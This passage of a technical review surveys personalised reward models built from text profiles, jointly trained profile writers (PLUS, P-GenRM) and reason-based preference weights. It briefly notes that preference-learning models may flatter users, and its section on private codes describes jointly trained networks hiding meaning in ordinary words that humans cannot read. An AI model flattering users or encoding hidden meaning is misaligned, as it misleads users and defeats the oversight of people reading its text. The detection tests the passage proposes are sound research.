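One ethical objection to profiles is that a company would be guessing people's values from a few choices, writing the guesses down and treating people accordingly. Sorensen and colleagues accept much of this objection and acknowledge that several different values could explain the same ratings, that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily, and that people may not want their values exposed.

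The researchers respond to the concern about stereotyping mainly by arguing that the common alternative, using demographics, is worse. It treats everyone in a group alike, while two people of the same age and country can have different profiles. They add that representing people by values they would endorse is fairer, because people can to some extent choose their values but not their country of birth. This second argument holds only if people have endorsed their profiles. In the experiments nobody saw their own profile, and the researchers leave asking people how well the profiles represent them to future work.

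Ryan and colleagues plotted SynthesizeMe's profiles by similarity and found no clear clusters by age, gender, religion or other demographics. This suggests that the profiles are not merely demographic stereotypes, although a two-dimensional plot can hide such patterns. Some profiles invent personal details. The examples in the optimised prompts include a "Reflective" in their late twenties and a 30-year-old "Alex", although the model was given only the users' conversations and choices. A developer can reduce this risk by asking the model for preferences about responses and forbidding guesses about age, occupation or personality.

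Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could protect their privacy by writing their own profiles, for example through an interview, and deciding what to reveal. They also offer clusters as a partial solution, since a shared profile contains less about any one person. But in their OpinionQA results, one cluster consisted almost entirely of people who call themselves conservative, even though the encoder had received no demographic information. Membership of that cluster reveals a person's politics about as clearly as a survey answer would.

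Both groups point out that users can read and correct a text profile, which they cannot do with a vector of numbers. Ryan and colleagues also warn that a model that learns what each user likes may tell users what they want to hear, and they recommend combining such models with strictly enforced ethical guidelines. Editable profiles give users more control but do not address this problem, because a user can sincerely ask for flattery.

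## Training the profile writer and the reward model together

A fluent profile can leave out the one fact a reward model needs. In one test, half the simulated users always preferred responses about cats and the other half always preferred responses about dogs. A language model prompted with a few of one user's past choices wrote that this person "prefers short, factual information". Responses about either animal can be short and factual, so the profile doesn't help predict the user's next choice.

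In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) train the profile writer on the reward model's mistakes. They call their system PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization). After training, its profile of a cat lover mentions an interest in "information about cat behavior and properties" but doesn't mention style. The profile writer reads a user's past choices or conversations but no stated reasons, so its profiles contain only a language model's inferences.

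### One loss for two models

PLUS consists of two language models. The profile writer π, with weights θ, reads the context c, which is usually two to four of the user's earlier choices, and writes a profile z. The reward model r, with weights φ, reads the profile together with a prompt x and a response. Both models learn by lowering the same loss:

L(φ, θ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, A, z) − r_φ(x, B, z))], with z drawn from π_θ(z | c)

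A is the response the user preferred, and E is the average over users, preference pairs and sampled profiles. This is the usual log loss of a user-conditioned reward model, except that training can also lower it by changing the profiles. A good profile is one that helps the reward model predict the user's preferences, so nobody has to define good profiles in advance.

Training repeats these steps:

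1. Take a batch of contexts, usually 256, each with a further preference pair from the same user.
2. Have the profile writer sample a short profile from each context.
3. Have the reward model score both responses in the pair with the profile in its input. The logarithm of the probability it gives to the preferred response is the profile's reward.
4. Update the profile writer by reinforcement learning, so that profiles with high rewards become more likely.
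5. Update the reward model on the same loss, treating the profiles as fixed text.

The profile writer doesn't receive the pair that determines its reward, so it has to find something in the earlier choices that helps predict a new one.

### Why the profile writer needs reinforcement learning

The reward model can learn by ordinary gradient descent because a small change in its weights changes its scores slightly. A profile is made of whole words, which can't change by small amounts, so the gradient of the loss can't pass through it to the profile writer's weights. The writer can't learn by imitation either, because nobody has a correct profile for it to copy.

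Reinforcement learning only needs a reward for each finished profile. Nam and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples profiles and makes those that earn a higher reward than expected more likely. The reward comes only after the last word, so another network, called the critic, estimates it from the unfinished profile. A word that raises this estimate gets some of the credit. PPO also limits how much the writer gains from changing a word's probability in one update, and a penalty keeps the writer's text close to what the original language model would write.

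The profile writer's reward for the same profile can change during training because the reward model is learning too. Suppose the writer produces "prefers cats" for a cat lover before the reward model has learned to use profiles. The reward model gives the preferred response a probability of 50%, so the reward is −0.69. Later it gives the same response 90%, and the reward rises to −0.11. The writer can also stop using a phrase just as the reward model learns to rely on it. Nam and colleagues chose PPO partly because it works well when several agents learn at once, a setting that has the same difficulty.

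### Results with simulated users

Two of the tests use UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated responses on several attributes. In UltraFeedback-P2, each simulated user cares about either helpfulness or honesty. In UltraFeedback-P4, users care about some subset of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The researchers removed response pairs on which all users agreed.

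The table shows pairwise accuracy with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model. PLUS and the untrained profiles both use a 3-billion-parameter profile writer. VPL, Poddar and colleagues' model, represents each user as a vector. In the "new pets" test, the models are trained on users who like cats or dogs, then tested on users who like birds or rabbits.

| Information about the user | Cats or dogs | New pets | UltraFeedback-P2 | UltraFeedback-P4 |
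|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled model) | 44.2% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| Vector (VPL) | 100% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| Past choices in full | 100% | 72.5% | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Untrained profiles | 96.2% | 85.8% | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| Jointly trained profiles (PLUS) | 99.8% | 93.7% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| True preferences | 100% | 100% | 69.1% | 70.6% |

Useless profiles like the one about "short, factual information" are rare in the cats-or-dogs test, where untrained profiles already reach 96%. Joint training matters more when the relevant difference is less obvious. On UltraFeedback-P2, it adds 9.5 points and does as well as supplying the true preferences, but a profile there only has to show which of two kinds of user it describes. The 69.1% reached with the true preferences may also be lower than what is possible, because Nam and colleagues found that models given those preferences improved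 with more than one pass through the data. On UltraFeedback-P4, PLUS closes only half of the gap between the pooled model and the model given the true preferences.

The new-pets test shows an advantage of text over vectors. A language model has already learned what rabbits are, so a reward model trained on profiles about cats can use a profile about rabbits. VPL learned vectors that separate cat lovers from dog lovers, and these do not help with rabbits. The test is weaker evidence about joint training, because the 8-point difference between trained and untrained profiles may be chance. Over three training runs, the 95% intervals for both are about 10 points on either side.

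Nam and colleagues also tested whether both models need training, and whether a stronger profile writer could replace joint training.

| Profile writer | Reward model | UltraFeedback-P2 | UltraFeedback-P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, trained | 3B, frozen | 42.2% | 53.5% |
| 3B, frozen | 3B, trained | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o, frozen | 3B, trained | 59.3% | 60.8% |
| 3B, trained | 0.5B, trained | 69.4% | 61.8% |
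| 3B, trained | 3B, trained | 69.9% | 62.5% |

Training only the profile writer fails, because the scores of a reward model that has never learned to score responses don't distinguish useful profiles from useless ones. With profiles written by GPT-4o, a much larger model, accuracy on UltraFeedback-P2 is 10 points lower than with joint training of two small models. On UltraFeedback-P4 the gap is less than 2 points, which could be due to chance because the test set has only 2,000 pairs.

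GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because its prompt did not mention how the users differed. In another experiment, Nam and colleagues told the PLUS profile writer that users typically care about the four attributes, which raised accuracy by about one point. They did not try this hint with GPT-4o, where it could have helped more because GPT-4o had no training from which to learn the relevant attributes. Such a hint is worth trying before joint training when developers know what their users disagree about.

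PLUS was almost as accurate when the context contained only earlier prompts and the responses the user had chosen as it was with full preference pairs. Without the rejected responses, its accuracy was 68.3% on UltraFeedback-P2 and 62.5% on UltraFeedback-P4. This matters because most chatbot users see one response at a time. However, these contexts contained only responses the user had preferred, while real conversation histories also contain responses that users disliked.

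Simulated users are much easier to model than real people. A few attributes determine all their choices, they never contradict themselves, and the test includes only pairs they disagree on. PLUS improved far less over a pooled model on PRISM, which has real users.

### One model that writes the criteria and applies them

In PLUS, one model writes the profile and another reads it. *P-GenRM* trains a single language model, based on Llama 3.1, to do both. For each prompt, the model writes a description of the user and a list of criteria with percentage weights. It then rates each response from 1 to 10 on every criterion and adds up the weighted ratings. The response with the higher total is the predicted choice.

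Since the model reads the prompt first, it can apply different criteria to different requests from the same person. One PRISM participant asked for music recommendations and, in another conversation, whether people are responsible for their immoral actions. Creativity and diversity of ideas each had a weight of 10% for the music request but were not criteria for the moral question, where "philosophical engagement" had a weight of 15%. The participant had asked for an AI willing to have philosophical conversations, so this criterion has some basis in a stated priority.

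The system uses three earlier choices per user and, for some of its training, PRISM participants' written wishes for an AI and their numerical reason ratings. The researchers first tested whether such information helps by giving it to OpenAI's o3 as a prompted judge on 15% of the PRISM data. The written wishes raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a description that o3 inferred from past choices by 1.6, and the reason ratings by 1.2. All three together raised it by 3.8 points, so the participants' statements and the inferred description seem to contain different information. The same wishes had barely helped the linear model in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, which could not process their text.

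Training has three stages:

1. *Imitation.* The o3 model writes descriptions, criteria and ratings from a person's choices and statements. The researchers filter these evaluations and train the smaller model to reproduce the ones they keep.
2. *Reinforcement learning.* The model now receives only past choices and has to infer what the person wants. A separate language model compares its evaluation with the person's actual statements and gives a coverage score from 0 to 1.
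3. *Harder pairs.* The researchers gradually add more difficult preference pairs and reward only correct predictions.

The reward in the second stage is:

R = 0.5 × coverage + 1 × correct

Here "correct" is 1 if the preferred response gets the higher total and 0 otherwise. A wrong prediction gets a reward of at most 0.5 and a right one at least 1, so the model cannot increase its reward by matching people's statements at the expense of predicting their choices. Unlike in PLUS, the reward for a given output doesn't change during training, because it depends on fixed labels and a separate judge.

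The second stage uses a person's statements as a training target instead of an input, so the trained model can serve people who have stated nothing. If a user in the training data has made no statement, a separate language model infers one from the user's choices, and the system learns to match that inferred statement.

### What each part contributes

The P-GenRM researchers removed parts of the training and measured how much accuracy the 8-billion-parameter model lost. Chatbot Arena has no statements by users, so all the preferences used in its coverage scores are guesses.

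| Version | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Without harder pairs | −1.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Without harder pairs or the coverage reward | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| Without harder pairs or the reward for correct predictions | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Imitation only | −5.9 | −8.2 |
| No training | −16.3 | −13.3 |

Rewarding correct predictions improves accuracy more than the coverage reward does, which adds about one point on each dataset (top two rows). That one-point gain is uncertain because the standard errors of the accuracies are between 0.6 and 1.7 points.

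On Chatbot Arena, the complete P-GenRM system identified the preferred response in 72.7% of pairs, compared with 67.2% for a pooled reward model of the same size. The gap probably overstates the benefit of personal information, because P-GenRM generates long reasoning before it scores, while the pooled model outputs a number directly. The researchers did not test a pooled model that also generates criteria and receives the same training.

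Accuracy also depends on the number of earlier choices. On Chatbot Arena, it was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one or two choices, the system did worse than the pooled model, so a developer could use a pooled model for each new user until three choices are available.

### Borrowing from similar users

Three choices are little evidence about a person, so *P-GenRM* can also use the choices of similar people. Before deployment, it converts the written preference analyses into vectors and groups them into 50 clusters. It then adjusts the cluster centres to help separate preferred from rejected responses. At test time, it assigns a user to the nearest cluster and picks the most similar users in that cluster. It scores the new responses several times with the user's own history and once with the history of each similar user.

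The final score is the average of the user's own scores plus the average of the similar users' scores. The two averages have equal weight, however many scores go into each. If the user's own history gives response A an average of 7 and response B an average of 6, and the similar users' histories give them 5 and 7.5, the totals are 12 and 13.5, so including the similar users changes the predicted preference from A to B.

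| Scores from own history | Similar users | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% |

Using only similar users does worse than using one score based on the person's own history, and about as well as the pooled model. Adding eight similar users to 16 individual scores improved the result by 2 points, but using 32 individual scores did almost as well. Standard errors were about 1.7 points, so the main benefit may be greater efficiency. Using 16 similar users instead of eight removed the gain, probably because the additional users were less similar.

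### Keeping joint training stable

Nam and colleagues warn that PLUS may be sensitive to settings such as the learning rates. They suggest first training the reward model on profiles from the untrained writer, so that the writer starts with a meaningful reward. They also suggest freezing the writer after one pass through the data and continuing to train only the reward model, whose input then stops changing.

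A system without personalisation offers some evidence for training the reward model before the profile writer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train one model to write evaluation criteria for a prompt and another to judge responses by them. They train the two models in long alternating phases, starting with the judge. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy over ten tests from 74.8% to 72.4%.

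They attribute the advantage of training the judge first to the randomness of the updates. With the criteria fixed, the judge's update varies only with whether its verdict was right. The writer's update also varies with which criteria it sampled. Their proof that the writer's updates are noisier assumes that its gradients are not much smaller than the judge's, which is plausible for two models of the same size. The experimental support is weaker than it looks from the averages, because one of the ten tests, on precise instruction-following, accounts for more than two thirds of the difference. On the other nine, training the judge first was ahead by only 0.8 points on average.

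### When a profile becomes a private code

Joint training rewards any profile that the reward model can use, whether or not the words in it keep their ordinary meaning. On UltraFeedback-P2, the profile writer could call everyone who cares about honesty "concise" and everyone who cares about helpfulness "detailed". The reward model would learn this code and predict well. But the profile would mislead users about what the system had learned, and a user who changed "concise" to "detailed" would unintentionally switch the reward model from favoring honesty to favoring helpfulness.

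Earlier research on communication between neural networks found this problem. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) fine-tuned two translation models that passed messages to each other in English, and their messages drifted far from normal English. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) used a game in which a speaker describes one of two similar pictures and a listener must pick it. When the speaker and listener both learned from scratch, the listener picked correctly 98% of the time, while people who read the same messages did no better than chance.

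Ordinary, true sentences can also carry a private meaning. In another version of the game, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture. It once chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess which one was meant. The trained listener picked the right one, apparently because the caption had gained some further meaning for the two networks, such as a yellow hat or a darker image. As the researchers let more parts of both networks learn together, the listener's accuracy rose from 88% to 96%, while people's fell from 92% to 88%.

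The penalty for departing from the original language model does little to prevent such a code. If the original model would write "concise" or "detailed" with equal probability, always choosing one of them incurs a penalty of only 0.69 nats. PLUS multiplies this by 0.01 or 0.001, so the weighted penalty is at most 0.007 nats. In the 70/30 example, revealing a person's taste lowers the loss by 0.316 nats, about 45 times as much. The penalty discourages gibberish, but it doesn't stop the profile writer from using familiar words with new meanings.

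The closest evidence for profiles comes from *POPI*, in which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a profile writer for a model that generates personalised responses. (They are a different group from the one that analysed PRISM's stated priorities.) In one version, they froze the generator while they trained the writer, then fine-tuned the generator. In another, they alternated between training the two models for several rounds. They then gave each writer's profiles to the original generator, which had not been trained alongside either writer.

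| Training | Average profile length | Win rate, fine-tuned generator | Win rate, original generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer first, then generator | 223 tokens | 58.1% | 52.5% |
| Alternating | 2,048 tokens | 54.6% | 17.0% |

The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged a response better suited to the user than one written without a profile. Profiles from alternating training worked with the generator trained alongside them but made responses much worse with the original one. A private code would produce this result, but the profiles' length could also explain it. They averaged almost exactly 2,048 tokens, so nearly all of them probably hit a length limit, and text that long could impair a 1-billion-parameter generator even if the words had their ordinary meanings.

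### Testing whether others can read the profile

A developer can look for a private code by giving the profiles to a model that did not train with the writer. If accuracy falls to the level reached with profiles from an untrained writer, joint training has improved the code and not the description. Nam and colleagues ran part of this test on PRISM by giving PLUS profiles to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The profiles raised GPT-4o's accuracy by between 6 and 21 points in three tests. They raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 3 points in two of the tests but did not raise it in the test with new users.

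These gains show that outside models can use the profiles, but the gains may not come from what the profiles say about individuals. Many of the published examples describe a preference for detailed and balanced answers, which most PRISM participants may share. Such a profile could help GPT-4o by describing the average participant. The developer should therefore also run a swap test on the outside model, and compare the result with the result for profiles from an untrained writer.

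A stricter test is to have human readers compare two people's profiles and guess which belongs to the person who made a given choice. If the reward model does much better than they do, it may be using something in the text that people don't see, or it may just be better at the task. Rewording the profiles helps to separate these explanations, because a paraphrase keeps the ordinary meaning and should barely change the predictions unless the reward model relies on particular phrases. Checking the vocabulary is not enough, because a sentence such as "Mike has a hat" would pass, just as the optimised profiles of Chen, Liu and colleagues did, with common English words making up 99.8% of the text.

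Developers can also reduce the risk by freezing the reader while the writer learns. *RLPF* (2024) trained a writer to help a fixed model predict users' future activities, such as which films they would watch. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) reward a profile by the probability that a fixed language model gives to the user's actual choice after reading it. In both cases, the profiles also helped other models. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested the profiles from their frozen-generator training on eight outside models. For explanations suited to a person's education, the average win rate was 70.8%, compared with 55.8% for untrained profiles. For role-play conversations, it was only 52.6%, and three of the eight models did worse with the profiles than without any.

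Freezing the reader only partly solves the problem, because the writer can still exploit that reader's quirks. When the speakers in the picture game trained with a fixed listener, people were still between 1 and 12 points less accurate than the listener. The writer also learns to leave out anything the frozen reader cannot use, even if a better reader could. For a reward model, a reasonable compromise is to train it on prompted profiles first, freeze it while the writer learns, and then train it once more on the finished profiles. Nam and colleagues' experiments with a frozen reward model do not test this, because their frozen model had never learned to score responses.

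## Turning reasons into numerical preference weights

A developer can also turn a person's reasons into a vector (a list of numbers) before the reward model uses them. In the simplest version, the model describes each response by a set of features φ, such as brevity and warmth, and gives each person a weight w for every feature:

r(x, y, w) = w · φ(x, y)

The dot means that the model multiplies each feature by the person's weight for it and adds up the results. Scoring takes little compute because the model processes each response only once and can then score it for any number of people with a few multiplications. If the features have names, a user can also change one weight and know how the scores will change, which isn't possible when the profile is a list of numbers that people can't interpret. The hard part is turning a remark like "The others made me scroll" into the right weights.

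### Averaging a person's comments

One early approach used people's verdicts without interpreting their remarks. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, studied a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with a verdict, usually with an explanation. Treating these commenters as annotators gave the researchers 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 people.

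They converted each comment into an embedding, a vector that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The average of a person's n comment embeddings then represents that person:

a = (1/n) Σ c(k)

A classifier predicts the person's verdict on a new conflict from this average and the conflict's title. The comments are in people's own words and often include their reasons, but they concern other conflicts, so they don't reveal the verdict being predicted.

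The table shows accuracy on a random split of the verdicts, on new annotators, and on new conflicts.

| Information about the annotator | Random split | New annotators | New conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged comments | 86.1% | 86.0% | 66.5% |
| ID only | 85.1% | 84.3% | 66.7% |
| None (always the commoner verdict) | 70% | 70% | 71% |

Most of the 86% accuracy comes from having other people's verdicts on the same conflicts in the training data, rather than from personalisation. The model with only an ID got 84.3% right for new annotators, even though an ID carries no information about a person who is absent from training. The averaged comments added 1.7 points. On new conflicts, which had no verdicts in the training data, the comments added nothing, and both models were less accurate than always guessing that the person was not in the wrong.

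Averaging also loses most of the information in a reason. If someone is strict about money and lenient about family quarrels, the average lies in between and fits neither kind of conflict.

### A few relevant comments

*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) tested which comments to include, using the same forum and the harder test with new conflicts. For each conflict, the study selected the annotator's comments with embeddings closest to the conflict's. The second measure in the table, macro-F1, gives the rarer verdict as much weight as the more common one.

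| Annotator's comments used | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 56.0% |
| All | 65.9% | 55.9% |
| 5 random | 67.1% | 58.1% |
| 5 most similar | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| 10 most similar | 69.7% | 60.1% |
| 30 most similar | 68.8% | 59.2% |

Using five similar comments worked better than using any larger number, and using everything a person had written was no better than using nothing. Selecting single sentences instead of whole comments removed most of the gain, perhaps because a sentence often makes no sense without the sentences around it.

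Henderson and colleagues expected annotators' statements about themselves, such as their age, job or opinions, to be especially useful. But when they restricted the selection to one type of such statement, macro-F1 reached at most 58.6%. Their search rules detected no such statements in about three quarters of the most similar comments. People's comments on comparable cases seem to be more useful than their statements about themselves, which is encouraging for anyone who collects reasons for individual choices.

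The 71.4% accuracy is only about as good as always guessing the more common verdict, so the improvement is mainly in recognising the rarer one. The researchers also didn't test five similar comments written by other people. Comments on similar conflicts may help because they show how the forum usually judges such cases. In Romanova and colleagues' study of news readers, other users' articles on matching subjects worked as well as the user's own.

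More data about a person may not help much in general. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several types of annotator model on a large collection of datasets with rating scales. The models did not do significantly better on people who had provided more labels, but they did do better on people who tended to agree with others. This is a problem for personalisation because a pooled model already does badly for people who disagree with the majority.

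### User Passport

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, trained a system to predict both an annotator's label and their explanation for it. The system does natural language inference, not reward modelling. The data come from VariErr NLI, the dataset of paired statements in the LeWiDi competition. Four annotators made 1,891 annotations of 488 items and explained each annotation in 14 words on average.

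The researchers call their way of representing annotators a User Passport. It joins three vectors:

z = [h; u; m]

Here h represents the two statements, u is a vector of 64 numbers that the classifier learns for each annotator, and m encodes the annotator's age, gender, nationality and education. The classifier predicts the annotator's labels from z. A second model writes the explanation. In one version, its prompt includes the classifier's predicted probabilities. In the other, called the prefixed bridge, a small network converts z into vectors that the second model receives before its prompt.

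| System | Macro-F1 for labels | Similarity to the annotator's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| User Passport without explanations | 70.5% | – |
| With explanations, from a prompt | 92.3% | 51.0 |
| With explanations, prefixed bridge | 93.9% | 53.4 |

Sarumi and colleagues conclude that modelling explanations greatly improves the prediction of labels. Their design makes this hard to believe, because the explanations could not have improved the classifier. In the bridge version, they froze the classifier while they trained the explanation writer, and in the prompt version, training the explanation writer could not change the classifier. The baseline of 70.5% comes from their earlier work, so the gain of more than 20 points may reflect a different training or testing procedure.

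The data are also too limited to support general conclusions. The test set has 50 items, and the researchers did no significance tests. Each of the four annotators has a unique combination of age, gender, nationality and education, so m works as a second ID. The classifier learns u from a person's labels, so it has no u for anyone new.

The generated explanations may still be useful for checking what a system has learned about an annotator, but some are poor. One ends with the classifier's probabilities, apparently copied from the explanation writer's prompt.

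### Deciding which feature gets the credit

None of the vectors described so far shows which property of a response a person liked. The same is true of a readable profile once a system has converted it into an embedding. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained a profile writer so that the embedding of each person's profile is close to those of the products that person reviews next. This improved recommendations, but the individual numbers in the embeddings are unlabeled, so a user can't check what they mean.

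Even with named features, a developer has to decide which differences between two options led to the choice, a problem known as credit assignment.

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses people's stated reasons to assign credit to the values behind their choices. The data come from a survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 explained at least one of their choices in writing. Human readers marked which values each explanation mentioned.

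The method starts with a table that shows which of five values each policy serves. A value's score is the sum of the points the participant gave to the policies that serve it. For one hypothetical participant, cost-effectiveness scores 100 and cooperation 80. But the table links cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so it scores 100 for everyone who hands out all their points, whatever they care about.

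Written reasons can correct this. If the participant gave 30 points to a policy linked to both values but mentioned only cooperation as the reason, the method removes the link between that policy and cost-effectiveness for this participant. Cost-effectiveness then falls to 70, and cooperation ranks first. Liscio and colleagues found that such corrections brought the estimated rankings closer to the judgments of human evaluators. They did not test whether the corrected rankings predict further choices. The method also assumes that a value people don't mention didn't matter to them, although they may have left it out because it seemed obvious.

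An older method learns weights from language without a fixed table. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), a person comments on an artificial agent's behavior. The system measures how positive the comment is, identifies which features it refers to, and updates its estimate of the person's weights by Bayesian linear regression. "Good job" raises the weights of all the features of that behavior, so vague praise, like a choice, doesn't show which features the person liked.

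### From machine-written reasons to named dimensions

Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose experiment with corrected inferences came up earlier, provide the most complete method for turning reasons into weights. They represent each option by an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Twenty choices cannot determine 4,096 weights, because countless combinations would fit them equally well. The researchers therefore look for a few directions in the embedding that correspond to reasons people might have. They find them in five steps:

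1. They sample 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons why someone might choose each option. The prompt asks for general tastes, such as "Drawn to slow-building atmospheric tension", and not for judgments of quality.
3. The language model groups these 1,000 or so reasons into themes and condenses the themes into 10 or 15 named dimensions. Each has a low and a high end, such as "Public" and "Private".
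4. The language model compares pairs of options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into a score for every option.
5. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, finds the direction v(k) in the embedding that best predicts the scores on dimension k.

These reasons only supply the terms to be weighted, and the person's choices and corrections then determine the weights. The person did not state these reasons, and they are not guesses about anyone in particular.

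To learn from a choice, the system subtracts the rejected option's embedding from the chosen one's and measures the difference along each named direction. With ten directions, this gives a vector u of ten numbers, and the system needs to learn only ten weights, θ, for each person. The predicted probability of the choice is σ(u · θ), as in a Bradley-Terry model.

### Letting people correct the inferences

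After each choice, a person can correct three statements about the dimensions on which the two options differ most, such as "You value tradition adherence". Each statement starts at one of five levels, which for movies range from "prefer to skip" to "love". The person can change its strength by moving it to another level.

Each level stands for a number. An affirmed statement keeps the number that the system inferred from the choice, and a removed one counts as zero. The average for each dimension, over all the times it appeared, gives a vector θ̄ that summarises what the person said. The system then looks for the weights θ with the lowest value of:

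L(θ) = −Σ log σ(u · θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is the usual log loss on the person's choices. The second, the ridge penalty, keeps the weights small so that a few choices can't produce extreme preferences. The third is a prior centred on the person's own corrections. It pulls the weights towards those corrections, and μ sets how strongly.

### An example with brevity and warmth

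Suppose that a person makes one choice, and that the chosen answer is one unit briefer and one unit warmer than the other. With only the ridge penalty (λ = 1 and μ = 0), the two weights have to be equal, because nothing distinguishes the features. The loss is lowest where the push from the choice equals the pull of the penalty:

w = 1 − σ(2w), so w ≈ 0.34

The model therefore weights the two features equally. If the person must choose between a brief, cold answer and a long, warm one, the weights cancel out and the prediction is 0.50.

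Now the person affirms brevity and removes warmth, which gives a prior of 1 and 0. With both penalties set to 1, the conditions for the lowest loss become:

2w(brevity) = 1 + (1 − σ(s)) and 2w(warmth) = 1 − σ(s), where s is the sum of the two weights

The resulting weights are 0.65 for brevity and 0.15 for warmth. Warmth keeps a small weight because the choice itself is still weak evidence that the person values it. The predicted probability that the person prefers the brief, cold answer rises to σ(0.65 − 0.15) = 0.62.

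| Evidence | Brevity | Warmth | Probability of preferring brief and cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| One choice, brevity affirmed and warmth removed | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| One choice, brevity affirmed and warmth set to −1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.73 |
| Two choices, the second for brief and cold over long and warm | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The correction in the third row is possible only when people can change the level of a statement. By removing a statement, a person can indicate that warmth didn't matter, but not that they dislike it. In the last row, the person corrects nothing but makes a second choice that separates the two features, which is slightly more informative than the affirm-and-remove correction. Corrections are therefore most valuable when the available options rarely separate the features, as when friendly answers are nearly always long.

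The real system also rescales the prior vector to the same length as the vector of weights estimated from choices alone. In the example, this reduces the prior for brevity from 1 to 0.48, and the prediction rises only to 0.56. Rescaling stops the corrections from overwhelming the choices. But if someone removes nearly every statement, the prior built from the few that remain is still scaled up to full length, so the system may overstate how much those statements matter to that person.

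### Two preregistered experiments

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and on movies with 449, after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans. About a third of the participants only made choices, and the rest were in the two groups that corrected statements. To measure accuracy, the researchers predicted each of a person's 20 choices from the other 19.

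For participants who only made choices, the analysis compared the ten named dimensions with ten random directions in the same embedding. For the others, it compared predictions with and without the corrections. The earlier figures for the gains from corrections used settings tuned on other participants. The table compares them with the gains under the settings the system used during the experiment, all in percentage points.

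| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, original | Movies, tuned | Movies, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Affirming or removing statements | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Changing the level of statements | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

The named dimensions brought the largest gains, and these gains persisted with either group of settings. But random directions are a weak baseline, since most of them are unrelated to what people care about. The researchers also tested principal component analysis, which ignores the reasons and finds the directions along which the options differ most. The named dimensions did better than those directions on moral dilemmas and about equally well on movies. So for movies, the reasons made the dimensions readable but the predictions no more accurate. The researchers did not report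 a comparison with a model that uses the full embedding, which is what a developer would normally start with.

The benefit of corrections depends heavily on μ. The original values, 2 for dilemmas and 1 for movies, gave the corrections too much influence, and with those settings only the gain of 1.8 points was statistically significant. For dilemmas, tuning usually gave values between 0.01 and 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot study with about 50 people to choose μ for each new topic.

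They also simulated participants whose preferences followed the ten dimensions and who made a mistake in about one correction in ten. With the original settings, the simulated participants' corrections improved accuracy on dilemmas by 3.7 points (affirm or remove) and 5.7 points (change the level), compared with 1.8 and 1.1 points for real participants' corrections. The real corrections were evidently less informative, either because people misjudge their own preferences or because the ten dimensions don't capture them.

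Even the tuned gains may be slightly too high. The researchers define the prior as an average over every trial in which a dimension appeared. Each dimension appeared about six times per person on average, and the suggested level always came from the option the person had chosen. Unless the researchers left out the choice they were predicting when they calculated the prior, about a sixth of it came from that choice. This would be the same kind of leak as giving a reward model the explanation of the choice it has to predict. Affirming statements about movies produced no gain, which suggests that any such leak is small.

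### Weights for AI responses

The method has not yet predicted anyone's choices between AI responses, but Wojtowicz and colleagues derived 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure, emotional resonance and formality, from a sample of 50 responses. These dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between the responses' embeddings, compared with 15% for both moral dilemmas and movies. Some of the remaining variation is probably in subject matter, which is irrelevant when two responses answer the same prompt.

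A more serious problem is that the dimensions overlap. On a scale where 1 means a dimension is unrelated to the others, the dimensions averaged 0.54, compared with 0.84 for movies and 0.88 for dilemmas. The list includes both "conciseness" and "efficiency", and both "actionability" and "practicality". If a user affirms one and removes the other, the system has to divide the credit between two names for nearly the same thing.

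The list also has no dimension for refusals or factual errors, although both were among the causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. The instruction to avoid judgments of quality may explain why errors are missing. A user who cares about either couldn't express that by correcting the 15 dimensions, but could mention it in a written comment. Developers could look for missing dimensions in people's own explanations, such as those in Community Alignment.

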